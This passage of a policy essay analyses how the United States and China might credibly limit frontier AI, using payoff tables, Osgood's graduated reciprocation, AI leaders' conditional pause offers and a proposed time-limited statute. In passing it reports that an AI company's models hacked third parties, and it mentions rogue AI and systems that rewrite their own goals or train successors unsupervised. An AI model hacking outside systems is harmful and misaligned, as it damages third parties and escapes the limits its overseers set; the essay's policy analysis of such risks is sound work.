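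The think tank argues that Chinese leaders have selfish reasons to limit AI. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI could threaten that by causing chaos across the country. This suggests a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to limit AI as long as the other does too. But the think tank also suspects that the Party trusts its control over Chinese laboratories and mostly fears an American model released in a hurry. If so, American restraint alone would remove most of the danger as the Party sees it, and China could keep racing while benefiting from the extra safety.

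Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as "fast follow", meaning that China stays close behind on models while it spreads AI through industry. This strategy is a better reason to think that China would gain little from racing alone. A country with that strategy gains less from reaching the frontier first, and if American developers were limited, Chinese developers would have fewer American advances to copy.

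Amodei thinks the temptation to race is very strong. In early 2025 he told ChinaTalk that AI's economic and military value made it rational for both sides to keep going unless there was "very strong evidence of danger". He still thought so a year later, though he added that he was no expert in international politics. Gao Wen's opinion matters more, since he advises the Chinese government, and he calls development "paramount". China also kept testing nuclear weapons after 1992 until its designers had apparently finished their most needed work.

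The evidence therefore favours 4 for a general slowdown or a low compute cap, but 2 is more plausible for a narrow limit on AI systems that build their own successors unsupervised. Gao himself would restrict systems that rewrite their own goals. In its post before the September talks, the state broadcaster also asked the two countries to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", which suggests that China might accept limits on dangers it considers genuine. Both conclusions are uncertain because nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how it weighs these things.

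### What each design would prove

A conditional promise has an advantage even if China would get 4 by racing alone, because it gives China no chance to race while the United States holds back. If China refuses, both countries race and China gets 1. If China limits first, it gets 3 if the United States keeps its promise and 0 if it doesn't. China should therefore accept if it sees no way to cheat and thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the United States will keep its promise.

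| Design | If racing alone pays China 2 | If racing alone pays China 4 | Evidence of American good faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral limit | China limits if it expects the American limit to hold | China races and the United States gets 0 | Strongest |
| Conditional promise | China accepts if it expects the United States to follow | The same, unless China can cheat | Very little before China accepts |
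| Time-limited limit | China can match it immediately | China races until the deadline, then may match it | Depends on the length and cost of the first term |

The promise is a weak signal because the United States gives up nothing until China accepts. Suppose keeping it would leave a containment-seeking government worse off by 4 units, and that government sees a 5% chance of acceptance. Its expected loss is 0.2, which it might gladly bear for the good publicity. At a 90% chance of acceptance, the expected loss would be 3.6, and the offer would be much stronger evidence of sincerity. So an offer with conditions that China is sure to refuse proves almost nothing, and Chinese analysts should look at how hard the conditions are to meet. Even if China accepted, a containment-seeking government might lose little, provided both countries slowed equally and the United States kept its lead.

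A unilateral limit is stronger evidence of American sincerity because China can exploit it. Making the limit temporary caps what the United States could lose, so the evidence is correspondingly weaker.

### Osgood's graduated reciprocation

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method meant to let a country prove its sincerity while protecting itself. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. The country announces a series of small conciliatory steps, explains their purpose, and invites its rival to respond. It carries out each step on schedule even if the rival hasn't responded. The steps should be easy to check and must never weaken the country's ability to retaliate. If the rival reciprocates, the country takes bigger steps. If the rival takes advantage, the country resists firmly but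 returns to small steps when it can.

Admirers of GRIT usually cite the events of 1963. On 10 June, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". The Soviet press printed his speech, and in August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni credited the gestures with easing tension. However, the Americans and Soviets had just finished large series of tests, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened their leaders only eight months before the speech, so the treaty might have come anyway.

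Critics doubt that the method works against a rival that wants to win. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1976 that concessions can calm a frightened state but encourage an aggressive one, and that it is hard to know in advance which kind one faces. Critics could also point to the Soviet Union's exploitation of an informal halt to nuclear testing that began in 1958. The Soviet Union ended the halt in 1961 with a series of tests it had prepared in secret.

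Osgood's small steps also conflict with the theory of costly signals. A step that any government could easily take is little evidence of the intentions of the government that takes it, and in Quek's experiment low-cost signals were mostly no more persuasive than signals with no cost. The early steps in GRIT are useful mainly because they lead to larger ones.

The United States could start by publishing its secret rules for licensing frontier AI models. The Center for American Progress suggests giving Chinese officials a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack, and it thinks it might be useful for American laboratories to publish research on controlling AI even if Chinese laboratories didn't. These steps would barely reduce the American lead. A later step could be a waiting period, followed by a cap if China had responded. American developers would keep their chips throughout, so the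 United States could resume racing, much as the country in Osgood's strategy could always retaliate.

### Conditional offers from AI leaders

Several leaders of American AI companies have said they would slow down if others did. At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Hassabis didn't say how anyone might meet the interviewer's condition.

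Amodei was more specific the next month, when Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked him about a five-year slowdown agreed between the United States and China. According to a transcript of the interview, StationLM's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I* (2026), he favoured one if "we can enforceably slow down, the Chinese can enforceably slow down, we have verification". He confirmed that Anthropic would have to slow down too.

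Amodei also said it wasn't going to happen. He put the commercial value of the next most powerful models in the tens of trillions of dollars, and thought they might decide which country was the world's leading power. He was much more hopeful about a treaty to stop AI models from helping anyone make biological weapons, since even dictators don't want those. He complained that when Chinese officials call for slowing down, it is "really cheap to say that", though a Chinese official could fairly say the same of his offer.

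In June Anthropic wrote that a meaningful pause would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", all stopping under the same conditions. It would also need assurance "that each can verify that the others have actually stopped", as the Council on Foreign Relations quotes the company. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* pointed out that Anthropic did not pledge to pause unilaterally. Yet it later paused training on new models, which was better evidence of its concern than the June offer. The pause came after the company disclosed in July that its models had hacked third parties, and training largely resumed once it had strengthened its safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress.

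Chinese specialists understood the terms of the pause proposed in June, but they were not necessarily convinced of the motive behind it. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the pause as collective and conditional, and notes that it would need both the United States and China. It also places the proposal within what it calls Anthropic's "AI safety narrative", which the company had been constructing for years.

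They had some reason to hesitate. Anthropic's May policy paper had said the main task was "to avoid squandering our advantage" over China. Only the first of the three steps in Amodei's September essay, admitting outside evaluators, was unconditional. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* reports that the day after the essay appeared, he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down.

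### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter says that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories ask the American government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

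The letter asks only for preparations for a slowdown. By one outsider's count on 28 July, the signatories included 546 people from Anthropic (about 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google (about 2%). Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. OpenAI added its own condition, saying that AI might "at some point in the future" speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, but did not define that point. Altman had said on a podcast after the Hugging Face attack that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios.

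The signatories disagreed about how many countries would need to join a slowdown. Dean Ball, who runs strategic planning at OpenAI, thought the United States and China would be enough to start. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone, so survival depended on coordination. Fortune (2026) called the letter careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signatories may have had the Trump administration in mind. Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, said the letter understated the danger.

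In September, state legislators asked for something more definite. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, with independent verification. They presented it as an addition to government action, because AI might advance faster than governments could respond. The framework would be an agreement among laboratories, so it wouldn't commit either the American or the Chinese government.

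All these offers depend on tools that don't yet exist, so China couldn't accept Amodei's terms today even if it wanted to. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) therefore proposes building an "Off Switch" first, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work on demand. Governments could then agree to halt when they had the political will. The United States could start on this alone. Paying for the means of verification would be a useful signal, because it would remove the government's best excuse for never keeping a conditional promise.

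### A conditional statute

Companies can't make an offer on behalf of the United States, but Congress can. A time-limited statute might work as follows:

1. For a first term of six months, American developers may not let an AI system design and train a more capable successor unless named engineers have approved its goals and training data.
2. China matches the limit by imposing the same requirement on its own developers in a published, binding rule. It must also declare the site of every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The United States declares its own sites on the same terms.
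3. A commission of five, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, decides whether China has done this. No more than three members may belong to one party. The commission publishes its finding and reasons a month before the term ends.
4. If the commission certifies the Chinese step, the limit continues and the commission reviews it every year. If not, the limit fades out over 90 days, and China can revive it later by taking the same step.

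The narrow limit fits what Chinese advisers have said they might accept. The exit clause names only China because the 1992 nuclear testing law lifted its ban if any country tested, and a test by India did so. The commission prevents a president from ending the limit by declining to certify anything, though a president could still delay nominations to it.

The possible loss is modest. If the limit halved the pace of frontier work, American developers would lose three months during the first term and a little under one more while it faded out. The American lead would shrink by just under four months if Chinese developers didn't slow down at all.

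### If China waited

A Chinese government might race through the first term and match the limit just before it expired. If racing alone is worth 2 to China, waiting is a mistake, because China gets 2 for the term instead of the 3 it would have got by matching from the start. If racing alone is worth 4, waiting gives China an extra 1 and the United States gets nothing.

Setting the limit for a short term reduces this loss, and a reward for matching it early could outweigh China's gain from waiting. For example, Congress might allow more sales of second-tier chips if China acted within two months. The reward would have to be worth more than 1 to China, and opponents would object that chip sales shrink the American lead further. China would also have to believe that the limit would lapse, since it could wait forever if it expected Congress to keep renewing it.

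Six months might be too short even if China is acting in good faith. China can write rules quickly when it wants to, and its first regulation of generative AI took effect in 2023, about four months after the draft. But China took almost four years to follow the American moratorium on nuclear testing, and a six-month version of the moratorium law would have lapsed in the spring of 1993. Congress could let the commission extend the term once if China had published a draft rule.

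### If nobody could confirm the Chinese step

The commission could easily confirm that China had published a rule, but it would be much harder to confirm that an engineer in Hangzhou had really approved a model's goals, because the approval leaves no trace outside the company. The limit that China seems most likely to accept is therefore among the hardest to verify.

Detection doesn't have to be perfect if the advantage of racing alone is moderate. Suppose racing alone is worth 4 to China, a genuine mutual limit is worth 3, and a race between both countries is worth 1. If China fakes compliance and escapes notice, it races alone. If the commission catches it before certification, both countries race. Faking is then better for China than a mutual limit only if its chance of escaping is above two thirds, so a 40% chance of detection would deter it. But if racing alone were worth 30, because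 it might bring lasting dominance, the commission would need to catch more than 93% of attempts.

False alarms could also end a limit that both countries obeyed. If the commission wrongly refused certification 10% of the time, such a limit would have only a 53% chance of surviving six reviews. It would therefore be sensible to certify only visible acts at first, such as the rule and the declared sites, and to ask for inspections later. American sceptics would object that this means trusting China's word, which would be largely true for the first year or two.

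### If the exit looked like a threat

Global Times could describe the statute as an ultimatum in which China obeys within six months or the United States races. That would be unfair, since the exit would only return things to how they were before the law. But Chinese officials might find it hard to take the required step in public without seeming to give in to American pressure.

Under Osgood's approach, the United States would invite a response and let China choose its form. Congress could do this by accepting any Chinese rule with an equivalent effect and imposing no new sanctions if China refused. Kennedy's condition was easier for a proud government to accept, because Soviet leaders could satisfy it by doing nothing. China would have to act, so American diplomats might do better to agree privately with Beijing on a Chinese rule before Congress voted, and let Beijing announce it as its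 own idea.

The deadline would also give both countries a reason to prepare for rapid development once the limit lapsed. American developers could stockpile chips and better algorithms, and Chinese officials would notice. The 90-day fade-out reduces the reward for stockpiling but can't remove it. If the United States kept the limit for the full six months and China declined to match it, a later American offer might still be more believable. Patell and Guest note that a record of restraint makes new commitments more credible. That benefit would be small if an election had changed the government in the meantime.
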